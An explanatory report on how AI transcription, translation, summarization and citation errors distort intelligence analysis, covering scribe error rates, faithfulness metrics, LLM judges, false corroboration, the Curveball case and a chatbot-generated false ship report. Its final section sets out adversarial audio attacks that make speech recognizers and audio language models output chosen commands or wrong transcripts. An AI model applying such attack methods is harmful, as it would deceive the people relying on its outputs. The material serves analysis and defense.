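The last two are easy to confuse, but they mislead an analyst in different ways. If the summary leaves out the cousin, the analyst cannot tell that the speaker had no direct knowledge. Dropping the "maybe" might lead the analyst to add a police search to Karim's file when the police had searched his neighbor.

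AI medical scribes have made several of these mistakes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, list a note that attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient, and another that said "take for one month" when the doctor had made continuing the drug conditional. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in a test on simulated medication histories, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

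Summarizing a news article in another language can remove doubt that was in the original. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, had the same model use three methods to summarize in Korean an English article about a man accused of manipulating a Wikipedia profile, which he denied. When the model translated the article first and then summarized it, the summary said that he had faced sanctions because of the manipulation. When it summarized first and then translated, the summary said that someone had "officially accused" him. Only the summary written in a single step kept the matter as a suspicion.

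(A summary can also go wrong because someone has hidden instructions to the summarizer in the source text, but that is an attack and not a slip.)

### Doctors' notes as evidence about intercepts

Automated medical scribes are the best available stand-in for intelligence systems that summarize live speech, because hospitals have measured the scribes' errors in daily use. Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

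The doctors found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented material, and 9.3% contained details from the visit that were wrong or attributed to the wrong person. About 5% had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Two-thirds had no problems.

Other published rates are much lower. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on scribes, mentions hallucination rates of 1–3% but notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. The test on medication histories found errors in 2% of 2,160 data points. Error rates per fact also differ greatly from error rates per note. If 2% of facts are wrong and errors are independent, a note with 30 facts has a 45% chance of containing at least one.

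The types of error that AI medical scribes make probably also occur in summaries of intercepts. Patients and doctors interrupt each other, change their minds and leave things unsaid, as people do on the telephone, and nothing about medicine makes a scribe more likely to drop an "if". Omission also seems to be a general problem. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found that all of them left something out.

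The rates carry over less well. A clinic has a microphone in the room, a predictable subject and a standard form for the note, and the patient usually wants the doctor to understand. An intercepted call may be noisy, in dialect and deliberately vague. Merged speakers may be less common in intercepted calls, though, when equipment records each side of the telephone line separately and so can show who said what.

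The largest difference is who does the checking. The doctors had been in the room, so they could notice a missing symptom or condition. An analyst who reads "the second man refuses to pay" has no memory of the call to compare it with and cannot phone the man to ask. Doctors' reviews therefore show how often scribes make mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes an analyst would catch.

### VoxSumm

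No comparable public test covers intercepted calls in foreign languages. The nearest in form is *VoxSumm*, which Jeon, Maltais and colleagues (2026) call the first multilingual benchmark for summarizing long recordings across languages. They took 10,045 pairs of BBC news articles and summaries in 24 languages and used a speech synthesizer to read the articles aloud in one voice, producing about 703 hours of audio. A system is given the audio of an article in one language and has to write a one-sentence summary in another. Half of the task runs from English into the other languages, and half into English.

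They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a single model that produced the summary directly from the audio. They also tested a cascade, in which a separate recognizer transcribed the audio, Gemini summarized the transcript, and a second copy of Gemini translated the summary. They scored the summaries against the BBC's own, using BERTScore and xCOMET, a learned translation measure. The figures below are for English audio and summaries in the other languages.

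| System | BERTScore | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, shown five examples | 0.727 | 0.411 |
| Single model, no examples | 0.691 | 0.302 |
| Cascade, summary before translation | 0.688 | 0.244 |
| Cascade, translation before summary | 0.684 | 0.263 |

Jeon and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that errors passing from stage to stage substantially damaged the cascade. The instructions they print for the cascade contain no examples, so the fair comparison is with the single model without examples, and the two score almost the same on BERTScore. The cascade did about a fifth worse on xCOMET, but in their own tests xCOMET matched human ratings less closely than BERTScore did.

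The order of the steps made little difference in the cascade, and which order was better depended on the measure. Order mattered more when a single model did both jobs in one response. Translating the whole article before summarizing it lowered BERTScore by an average of 0.081 when translating from English and 0.012 when translating into English. Most of the larger drop came from Qwen3-Omni, which fell by 0.448 when it had no examples. Without that result, the average drop is about 0.01. Jeon and colleagues explain that when the translation was long, models sometimes produced no summary or began adding made-up text towards the end of the translation.

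The advice to summarize first therefore makes sense for weaker models but matters little for strong ones. In intelligence work, it has a drawback that the scores don't measure. If the system translates only the summary, an analyst has no full English translation to consult when a sentence looks odd.

VoxSumm is an easier test for a cascade than intercepts would be, because a synthetic voice reading news is easy to transcribe and the published cascade results start from English. Even so, Qwen3-Omni scored 0.017 higher on average when it was given the written article instead of the audio, and 0.049 higher when the summary had to be in Amharic. A cascade that starts from Pashto telephone calls would presumably lose much more.

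The benchmark also doesn't measure faithfulness directly, and its scores would probably fall only slightly if a summary said "fifty" instead of "fifteen". Human raters listened to the recordings, but they gave each summary a single mark for being accurate, engaging and informative. They preferred the models that wrote longer summaries with more names, and each extra name is another chance for a mistake.

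### Smaller models and rarer languages

Ryu and colleagues used a measure closer to faithfulness. They had four models with publicly available weights summarize 200 English news articles in 24 languages, and a language model scored each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. The table gives the average scores for languages with little training data.

| Model | Summarize, then translate | Translate, then summarize | Single step |
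|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.55 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 3.20 | 2.02 | 3.25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.50 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.02 | 4.01 | 4.08 |

Again, the order hardly matters for the best model but can ruin a weaker model's output. In languages with plenty of data, Qwen3.5-9B scored about 4.5 in either order. Errors also varied by language. From one football article, a model correctly wrote "Scottish Cup semifinal" in German, but wrote "Scottish Cup final" in Hungarian and "Champions Cup semifinal" in Turkish.

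*Preserving What Matters* (2026) tested summaries of text from screenshots, which professionals had translated into nine languages. Faithfulness scores differed by at most 0.12 across the ten languages, counting English. Scores for hallucination were between 9.95 and a perfect 10, but fell to between 3.6 and 7.0 when the models had to compress groups of items into one summary. Severe compression therefore lowered scores far more than the language did.

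The two studies are compatible. The models in *Preserving What Matters* read and wrote the same language, and people had reviewed the translations, so the study did not test the step where a cascade would go wrong. Its result on compression is still a warning for intelligence work, because a daily digest of forty calls requires the same kind of compression.

### How researchers score faithfulness

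Human annotators read the source and mark each sentence of the summary as supported or unsupported, and their judgments depend on their instructions. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) counts a sentence as consistent even if it omits "one, some or all" specific details. Under that rule, an annotator could reasonably approve "Yusuf is bringing fifteen pumps on Thursday" even though it omits the road.

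The rule is right for most details and wrong for conditions. Leaving out "on Thursday" makes a statement weaker, and the source still supports it. Leaving out "if the road is open" makes it stronger, because a conditional promise does not imply an unconditional one. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, give a definition that brings this out:

P(y) ⊆ P(y*),

where P(y) is the set of statements in the summary y, and P(y*) is the set in a trusted reference y*. Every statement in the summary must also be in the reference. "Yusuf is bringing fifteen pumps" is not in a reference that contains only the conditional version, so by this test the lost condition counts as an added fact. (A summary that is missing half the call passes, because faithfulness doesn't measure completeness.)

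Entailment checks automate the comparison with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The model checks each summary sentence against the source, and the score is the share of sentences that pass, as *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes. A ten-sentence summary scores 0.9 whether its only mistake is "fifty pumps" or the wrong day for an unimportant meeting.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) explains that question-answering checks pick out key phrases in the summary, write a question about each, and have a model answer the questions from the source. For "fifty pumps", a check might ask how many pumps Yusuf is bringing, find "fifteen" in the source and report a mismatch. It could easily miss the lost condition, because the questions come from the summary, which never mentions the road.

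The newest method is to use a large language model as the judge, with instructions that can be stricter than the human rules above. The prompt in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) tells the judge to penalize "subtle distortions of meaning or certainty", which should cover the missing "maybe" and "if".

### Where the scores fail across languages

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compares the verdicts of three judges with human labels. Jev is a model that outputs only the probabilities of possible verdicts, and the other two are ordinary language models. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faithful and unfaithful items, so guessing would score 50%.

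| Judge | Spotting hallucinations in summaries, 10 languages | Checking answers against source passages, 5 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 85.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-6.1 | 79.2% | 73.5% |

These scores can make a judge seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful summaries, and 100 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful. It catches 80 of the unfaithful summaries and approves the other 20. It also rejects 180 faithful summaries, so fewer than a third of its rejections are correct.

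Model judges can be more lenient in rarer languages. When Liu and colleagues tested quiz answers in 23 languages, Jev often accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These mistakes made up about 2% of its verdicts in well-resourced languages and 8% in languages with little data. GPT-6.1 made them only 1% of the time in languages with little data, which fits the finding of *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) that a model judges better in languages it knows better. People also find the task harder in some languages. Abdaljalil and colleagues' annotators agreed most in English and least in Hindi, where the models they tested were also weakest.

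Different models judging the same summaries can also give very different answers. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of 1,000 Bengali summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) had four models score human-written summaries. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, and the language for 3%. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text raised one model's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32.

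In *M-GATE* (2026), however, the average mark of three LLM judges followed the average of three people as closely in low-resource languages as in others. That benchmark tests grammar and translation, not summaries, and averaging the judges' marks hides their disagreements. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges for several languages or for low-resource ones, and found that relying on a single judge, rather than averaging several, was widespread.

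Jeon and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, both the audio and the original article, and report a correlation of 0.98 with human scores in French, Korean and Amharic. But the summaries came from another Gemini model, and language models tend to favor their own output. Fluency was also scored out of 3 and the other three criteria out of 5, which would by itself raise a correlation calculated across all four. An agency's judge would have the audio but no original article, so it would have to get "fifteen" right from the audio where the recognizer had got it wrong.

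## Losing the link between a claim and its source

An agency can play the audio to a judge, human or machine, only if it can still find the recording behind the summary. This requires provenance, a record of where a claim came from and every step it has gone through since. For the sample call, a full record would link "fifteen pumps" in a finished report to the exact second of the 1 June call when the man said the number. It would also list the recognizer, the translator and anyone who edited the text.

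The table lists what each hand-over tends to drop unless the designers take trouble to keep it.

| Hand-over | What tends to disappear | Question that becomes hard to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording to transcript | The time of each word; alternatives such as "fifty"; the recognizer's version | Where in the call should a linguist listen? |
| Transcript to translation | The speaker's own wording; other meanings, such as "engines"; the translator's name or the model's version | Could he have meant something else? |
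| Translation to database | The sentence around each field; whether software or a person identified Yusuf | Did he say that Karim owns the warehouse? |
| Database and translations to summary | Which call each statement came from | Does this rest on one call or five? |
| Summary to finished report | Who was speaking and how he knew; which steps a machine carried out | Did last week's report rely on the same man? |

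A claim can lose all of this and still be true, but the losses matter when someone has a reason to doubt it. Suppose that in August the agency learns that one version of its recognizer often confused "fifteen" with "fifty". If each record includes the version, a simple query can list the suspect records. Otherwise the agency has to recheck every quantity in the database or leave them all unchecked.

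Agencies also deliberately withhold a source's identity because exposure could get the source killed. Giving each source a fixed code would keep most of the benefit of naming the source, because readers could see which reports came from the same person without learning who it was.

### One call counted three times

Analysts become more confident when separate sources agree. False corroboration is agreement between items that look separate but have the same origin.

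Suppose an analyst thinks there is one chance in ten that smugglers use Karim's warehouse, which is odds of 1 to 9. She also thinks that a call like the sample call is four times as likely if they do use it. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by that ratio:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9,

which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

Now suppose she finds the call in a search of transcripts, finds a delivery in the entity database and reads about a delivery in the daily summary. If she takes these for three sources, she multiplies by 4 three times:

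1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9,

which is a probability of 64/73, or 88%. In the vocabulary of Directive 203, one conversation has moved her from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

Her arithmetic would be right for three independent sources. When items may share an origin, the ratio for the second has to take the first as given:

P(second item | smugglers, first item) / P(second item | no smugglers, first item).

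Once the transcript exists, the software creates the database entry whether or not smugglers use the warehouse. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 31%. Many real cases fall in between. If a second caller mentions the delivery but heard about it from Yusuf, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the probability only to 40%.

Processing the recording again can't raise the 31%. If a second recognizer also outputs "fifteen", the man is more likely to have said it, although two recognizers trained on similar speech may make the same mistake. But the analyst already assumed that he said those words when setting the ratio at 4. Even if the wording were certain, he could still be lying or talking about ordinary pumps.

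This is an easy mistake to make in a large system. An assistant that searches transcripts, database records and summaries together could tell an analyst that three sources mention the delivery. The false merge of the two Karims was similar, because a linking error produced the evidence that seemed to confirm it.

### Curveball

The best-documented case of a claim that went further than its source could support involved no language models. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American agencies concluded that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants, relying almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Investigators found no such plants after the invasion. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had asked to explain the prewar intelligence failures, published a long account of the case.

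Curveball was an asylum seeker, and the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that German intelligence controlled him. The Germans debriefed him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from people. Defense HUMINT issued 95 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, and the CIA issued five more in 2000.

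Analysts in Washington had German officers' accounts of what an Iraqi had said, but could not question him themselves. The Germans said he would refuse to speak to Americans, and said several times that he spoke no English. An American official met him in May 2000 to check whether he had been exposed to a germ agent, and found that his English was excellent. In late January 2003 the CIA asked for transcripts of the questions and answers. Its local station was still trying to get them three days later, nine days before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the Iraqi's claims to the United Nations.

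The evidence from Curveball had mostly arrived by September 2001, but the wording went on getting firmer.

| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests"; no confirmation |
| October 2001 | Paper by the CIA's weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "we know" that Iraq has mobile production units |
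| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment | "High confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

The first version cited one source. The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other three one each.

Those three were weak. One recanted in October 2003. Another turned out not to be the direct source of the report attributed to him. The third had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator. It did not recall his report or attach the notice to it electronically, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text. By July 2002 analysts were using his claims again. The October estimate took his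 claims from a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. In February 2003 a Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech. He raised no objection because he didn't know that one of the claims came from this man.

The doubts about Curveball had a similar history. Different people held different parts of the picture.

| Who | What they knew | What they lacked or set aside |
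|---|---|---|
| Defense HUMINT | The content of his reports | It made no attempt to check him and considered itself a "conduit" |
| CIA operations officers | Signs of heavy drinking, a period when the Germans couldn't find him, and a warning that he might be inventing things | Until shortly before Powell's speech, several didn't know how much depended on him |
| CIA weapons analysts | His reports and many of the warnings | They judged him reliable because his account was detailed and technically sound |
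| Analysts at other agencies | His reports | The CIA didn't share the warnings with them |
| Powell | The claims, with several apparent sources | Nobody told him about the doubts or about the known fabricator |

The most direct warning came in the autumn of 2002, when, according to a CIA division chief, a German representative told him over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other good sources. He later said he took his doubts to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned them to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin didn't remember any such meeting, and Tenet said he and the division chief hadn't discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission concluded that the criticism became milder as officials wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy.

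The estimate said the agencies deemed the defector Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a reader outside the field would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

Much of what seemed to confirm his story added little. The CIA had checked that certain buildings stood where he said they did, but he could have known that whether or not anyone made germ weapons inside, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1. After American forces found two trailers in the spring of 2003, officials showed him photographs, and he recognized components similar to the ones he had described. For a while the trailers seemed to confirm his story, which in turn seemed to explain them. Investigators later concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen.

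Analysts gave less weight to evidence against him. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile plants supposedly took, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq at times when he claimed to be working on the program. The agencies recalled his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion.

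It is less certain how much Curveball himself exaggerated. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German officials say he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The Commission, however, records a claim that he was present when an accident during a production run killed 12 workers. The Germans had an interest in blaming Washington, since their own service kept officially supporting his reports while its representative disparaged him in private. But if they are right that his information was mostly second-hand, the reporting chain also lost the distinction between what he had seen and what he had heard.

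Better provenance would have helped the later readers of Curveball's claims. The division chief and Powell could both have seen that a hundred reports came from one man whom nobody had vetted, and Powell spent several days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech. The Commission found that no system tracked which sources had gone into which finished papers, so the agencies had no easy way to find everything that depended on Curveball. Better provenance would not have exposed him as a liar, however. Some of the analysts who trusted him knew where the reports came from, and the Commission put the main blame on a strong assumption that Iraq must be hiding weapons.

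### The Chinese ship's cargo

A more recent case did involve a language model. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an episode from spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran.

According to CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, which the resulting report described as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report.

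The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false".

The second AI step may have done as much harm as the first. Readers can tell that an answer in a chat window came from a chatbot, but the same answer in the usual report format looks like the work of people who have checked their sources. Schuler (2026) makes this point about the format in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. It isn't clear whether the report mentioned the chatbot or cited the underlying intelligence. The officials who stopped the operation could evidently still reach that intelligence, so some link had survived, but nobody seems to have followed it until very late.

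All four of CNN's sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch responded to its questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anybody planted false information. The accounts also don't specify whether the signals intelligence included speech or foreign text, so the case is evidence about fusion and formatting, not about recognition or translation.

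Several other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so the five articles count as one source. Schuler attributes the boarding preparations to two of CNN's sources, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes them to all four. At least one attribution is wrong, and a reader of only the Ynet version would think the claim better supported than a reader of Schuler's would.

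### Intelligence Community Directive 206

American agencies have rules about sources. The first version of Directive 206 dates from October 2007, two years after the Commission's report, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. ODNI's 2015 version, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, replaced it.

The directive requires a numbered endnote wherever an analyst cites a source or bases a judgment on one. The endnote must identify the source well enough for a reader to find it, and should point to the "most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access, its possible bias or the chance of deception. The directive strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including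 which of them genuinely corroborate one another.

Such a summary would have been valuable in October 2002, but the directive doesn't require one. The endnotes alone might not have helped much. They identify reports and the organizations that published them, so a reader could have seen 95 separate entries from Defense HUMINT without learning that one man was the source of them all.

The directive covers the types of assessment that each agency designates, so its rules apply at the end of the chain. A translated call is a source for such an assessment, and the steps that produced the translation need no endnote. An analyst who doesn't speak the language of the sample call can't analyze the recording, so she could reasonably cite the English text as the most original source in a usable form. A source can also be a data record, so an endnote citing the delivery entry in the entity database might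 satisfy the rules too. The reader would then have to trace the entry to the call without help from the endnote.

As an exception for urgent work, an agency that can't include the sources in time may issue the product without them and add them within 30 days. That is reasonable for most warnings, but in the case of the Chinese ship, aircraft were in the air long before such a deadline would have passed.

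In December 2024, ODNI added rules about AI in a supplementary standard, 206-01. According to Pangea Research's guide, the standard treats AI tools as sources, and analysts have to cite them in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should say who created the data and what has been changed since. These are good rules for a cascade, but ODNI wrote them for open-source and commercially available information. Federal News Network reported that they cover AI-generated reporting and services, especially in open-source work. They probably do not cover a model that translates an intercepted call.

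### Citations written by language models

An assistant that drafts reports could also write the endnotes. The best measurements of how well models cite sources come from civilian research assistants, which search the web and write reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews these measurements. On a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, the share of citations whose source supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. At these rates, a report with 20 citations would have four or five unsupported citations if Deep Research wrote it and about one if Claude did.

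A stricter benchmark used 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These scores are marks against a list of criteria, so they can't be compared directly with the other figures. Newer systems may well do better. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether those pages supported the facts. Models did worst on support for the facts, which is also the hardest of the three for a busy reader to check.

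The table compares the directive's demands with what a citation test can show.

| Directive 206 asks that | Can a citation test check it? |
|---|---|
| A reader can find the source | Yes, and a program can do it cheaply by looking up the link or record number |
| The source's relevance is apparent | Partly, by comparing the claim with the source |
| The citation points to the most original source | Only if someone has recorded how the sources derive from one another |
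| The summary identifies real corroboration | Only with the same record |

On present figures, model-written citations would fail to meet the directive too often to go into a finished report unchecked. Even a perfect score would not resolve the problems in the bottom two rows of the table. A model could support the claim about Karim's warehouse with three endnotes, citing the translation, the database entry and the daily summary. All three links would work and all three texts would support the claim, so the model would score 100%, but the reader would see three sources for information that came from one call.

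Software can prevent some of these failures more reliably than a model can. If the system stores a record number with each piece of text and copies that number into the endnote, the model cannot invent a source. This works best for extractive summaries, which copy whole sentences. When a model writes a new sentence from several calls, it still has to select which calls to cite and can select the wrong ones.

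The system could also give each recording a number and attach it to every transcript, translation, database entry and summary made from that recording. Before an analyst counted sources, a program could count the distinct numbers behind them. It would find only one number behind the three endnotes about the warehouse. This would not have caught the *Vanity Fair* article, because a magazine doesn't carry an agency's record numbers, so someone would have had to ask who the unnamed defector was.

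## Audio made to be transcribed wrongly

An analyst who traces a claim back to its recording can compare the transcript with what the man said. Most mismatches will be accidents, but someone who expects a machine to transcribe his calls could cause one on purpose. An attacker makes targeted adversarial audio by altering sound so that a recognizer outputs a sentence he chose while people hear something else. In the sample call, the second man would hear about fifteen pumps and Karim's warehouse, while the transcript might read "Yusuf is ill and staying at home". An untargeted attack makes the transcript wrong without letting the attacker choose the wrong words.

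### How a faint noise changes the text

A second of audio is usually represented as 16,000 numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly. The effects of random changes on the recognizer mostly cancel out, but an attacker can calculate changes that all push its output in the same direction.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, added either random noise or noise calculated to cause transcription errors to recordings of people reading English aloud. When they limited every change to 0.1% of the recording's peak level, random noise left the word error rate of a small version of Whisper at about 5%, the same as for clean audio, while calculated noise raised it to 38%. With a limit of 2%, the error rate was 6% for random noise and 96% for calculated noise.

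Those were untargeted attacks. For a chosen sentence, most later work builds on the objective that Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, published. They look for the change δ that gives the lowest value of

|δ|² + c × ℓ(x + δ, t),

while keeping δ below a set loudness. Here x is the original recording and t is the text the attacker wants. The first term, |δ|², adds up the squares of all the small changes, so it is low when the added noise is quiet. The second term, ℓ, measures how far the recognizer is from writing t. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recognizer gives to t, so it is 0 if the recognizer is certain of t and about 14 if t has one chance in a million. The constant c sets how much extra noise the attacker will accept for a closer match.

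Developers use the same measure, ℓ, to train such a recognizer, setting t to the correct transcript and adjusting the model until it produces that text. An attacker instead leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the sound until the model produces the wrong text.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recorded sentences, chose ten wrong transcripts for each, and added noise to make DeepSpeech, an open recognizer now long out of date, produce them. It produced exactly the chosen text every time. On average the noise was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, or about 3% of its amplitude. They compare that difference to the one between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences and output nothing when someone was speaking.

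Carlini and Wagner knew every parameter of the recognizer and gave it the altered file directly, which made the attack easier. Most of the altered files also failed when random noise too faint to notice was added, according to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019). Carlini and Wagner could make the files survive noise or MP3 compression, but only by making the change 10 to 15 decibels louder, which is three to six times the amplitude. Another 2018 attack, CommanderSong, worked when played through a loudspeaker, but its developers tested it only on music.

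### Noise for audio language models

Researchers have since turned to language models that accept audio directly. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used full access to Qwen2-Audio to design noises a few seconds long that would make it respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen" or told it to send money. The noises worked every time when given to the model as audio files.

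They then played a noise through a laptop's speaker and recorded it on an iPhone, and the success rate fell to zero. The rate rose to 100% when they recalculated the noise to allow for the distortions that a speaker, a room and a microphone cause. That figure comes from ten runs of the model with different random settings, so it doesn't show how well the noise would work in other rooms or with other phones. The test also didn't include anyone talking over the noise.

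In a separate test, the laptop played noise and speech together, and the aim was only to make the transcript wrong. "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" was transcribed as "Peter, look at the front of this dino."

An attacker may need access to only part of a model. Qwen2-Audio has an audio encoder, which turns sound into a long series of numbers, and a language model, which turns those numbers into text. The encoder is public because it comes from Whisper. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the encoder. The researchers had a speech synthesizer say a command, then calculated a noise that, when added to other recordings, made the encoder's output nearly the same as its output for the command. The noise was universal, meaning that it also worked on recordings that had not been used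 to calculate it.

The researchers made one noise for each of three commands and tested each noise on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. The table shows how often the output matched the command exactly. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted spellings such as "Quinn".

| Command | Telephone-style recordings | Difficult audiobook recordings | One-second recordings of single words |
|---|---|---|---|
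| "Hey Qwen" | 78% | 79% | 61% |
| "Unlock the door" | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Random noise of the same strength never produced a command. The rates are high for a method that ignores half of the model. But Ziv and colleagues added the noise to finished files, so the telephone-style column shows that the method works on that kind of speech, not that it would work over a phone call. All the speech was in English.

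A universal noise would also be a clumsy way to plant information, because it replaces whatever the caller says with the same few words. An agency that intercepted thirty of his calls would have thirty identical transcripts.

### What an attacker on an intercepted line would need

The most successful attacks assume knowledge of the target recognizer, which a caller would rarely have because agencies don't publish which recognizers they use. Some attacks work without this knowledge by sending recordings to the target system and adjusting the sound based on its output. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several of these, including attacks on commercial speech services. A caller can't do this to an intelligence agency because he never sees its transcripts. He would have to develop his noise using another recognizer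 and hope that it also worked on the agency's.

Evidence is mixed on whether such attacks transfer to other recognizers. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that four attacks built on other types of recognizer barely affected a small version of Whisper. Its word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% it had on clean audio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that a different method, which alters features of the speech and then resynthesizes it, did transfer. Audio built to defeat the same small Whisper also caused errors in smaller and larger versions and in recognizers with a different design. The two results are compatible because the attacks used different methods and started from different models.

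Attack noise seems to transfer most easily from a public model to models derived from it. This matters because fine-tuning, or training a public recognizer further on one's own recordings, is a sensible way to handle dialects and mixed languages. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four public recognizers on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the fine-tuned models with noise calculated only on the public versions. The attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and from 24.7% to 110% for a mid-sized Whisper model in Arabic. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness.

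An agency that fine-tuned Whisper on its own intercepts would probably have the same problem, even if it kept the finished model secret. However, this attack is untargeted, so it could stop a watch list from matching "warehouse", but an attacker couldn't use it to plant a false delivery in the entity database. There is therefore much stronger evidence that an outsider could hide a call from a secret recognizer than that he could make it write a chosen sentence.

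The telephone adds more obstacles. Most of these attacks calculate the noise for a finished recording, but the man in the sample call hasn't said his sentence when he dials. He would need to play a universal noise near the phone, or play a prepared recording instead of talking live. The noise would then have to work despite the effects of the microphone, any noise suppression in the handset, lost data packets and the codec, which compresses speech for transmission.

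Codecs save space by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice, so they should weaken an attack that relies on such detail. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) argues that its changes to the audio should survive because codecs would treat them as part of what people need to hear. But the paper acknowledges that telephone networks make attacks harder, and its attacks target software that detects fake voices, not speech recognizers. Neither Sadasivan and colleagues nor Ziv and colleagues sent their noise through a telephone network.

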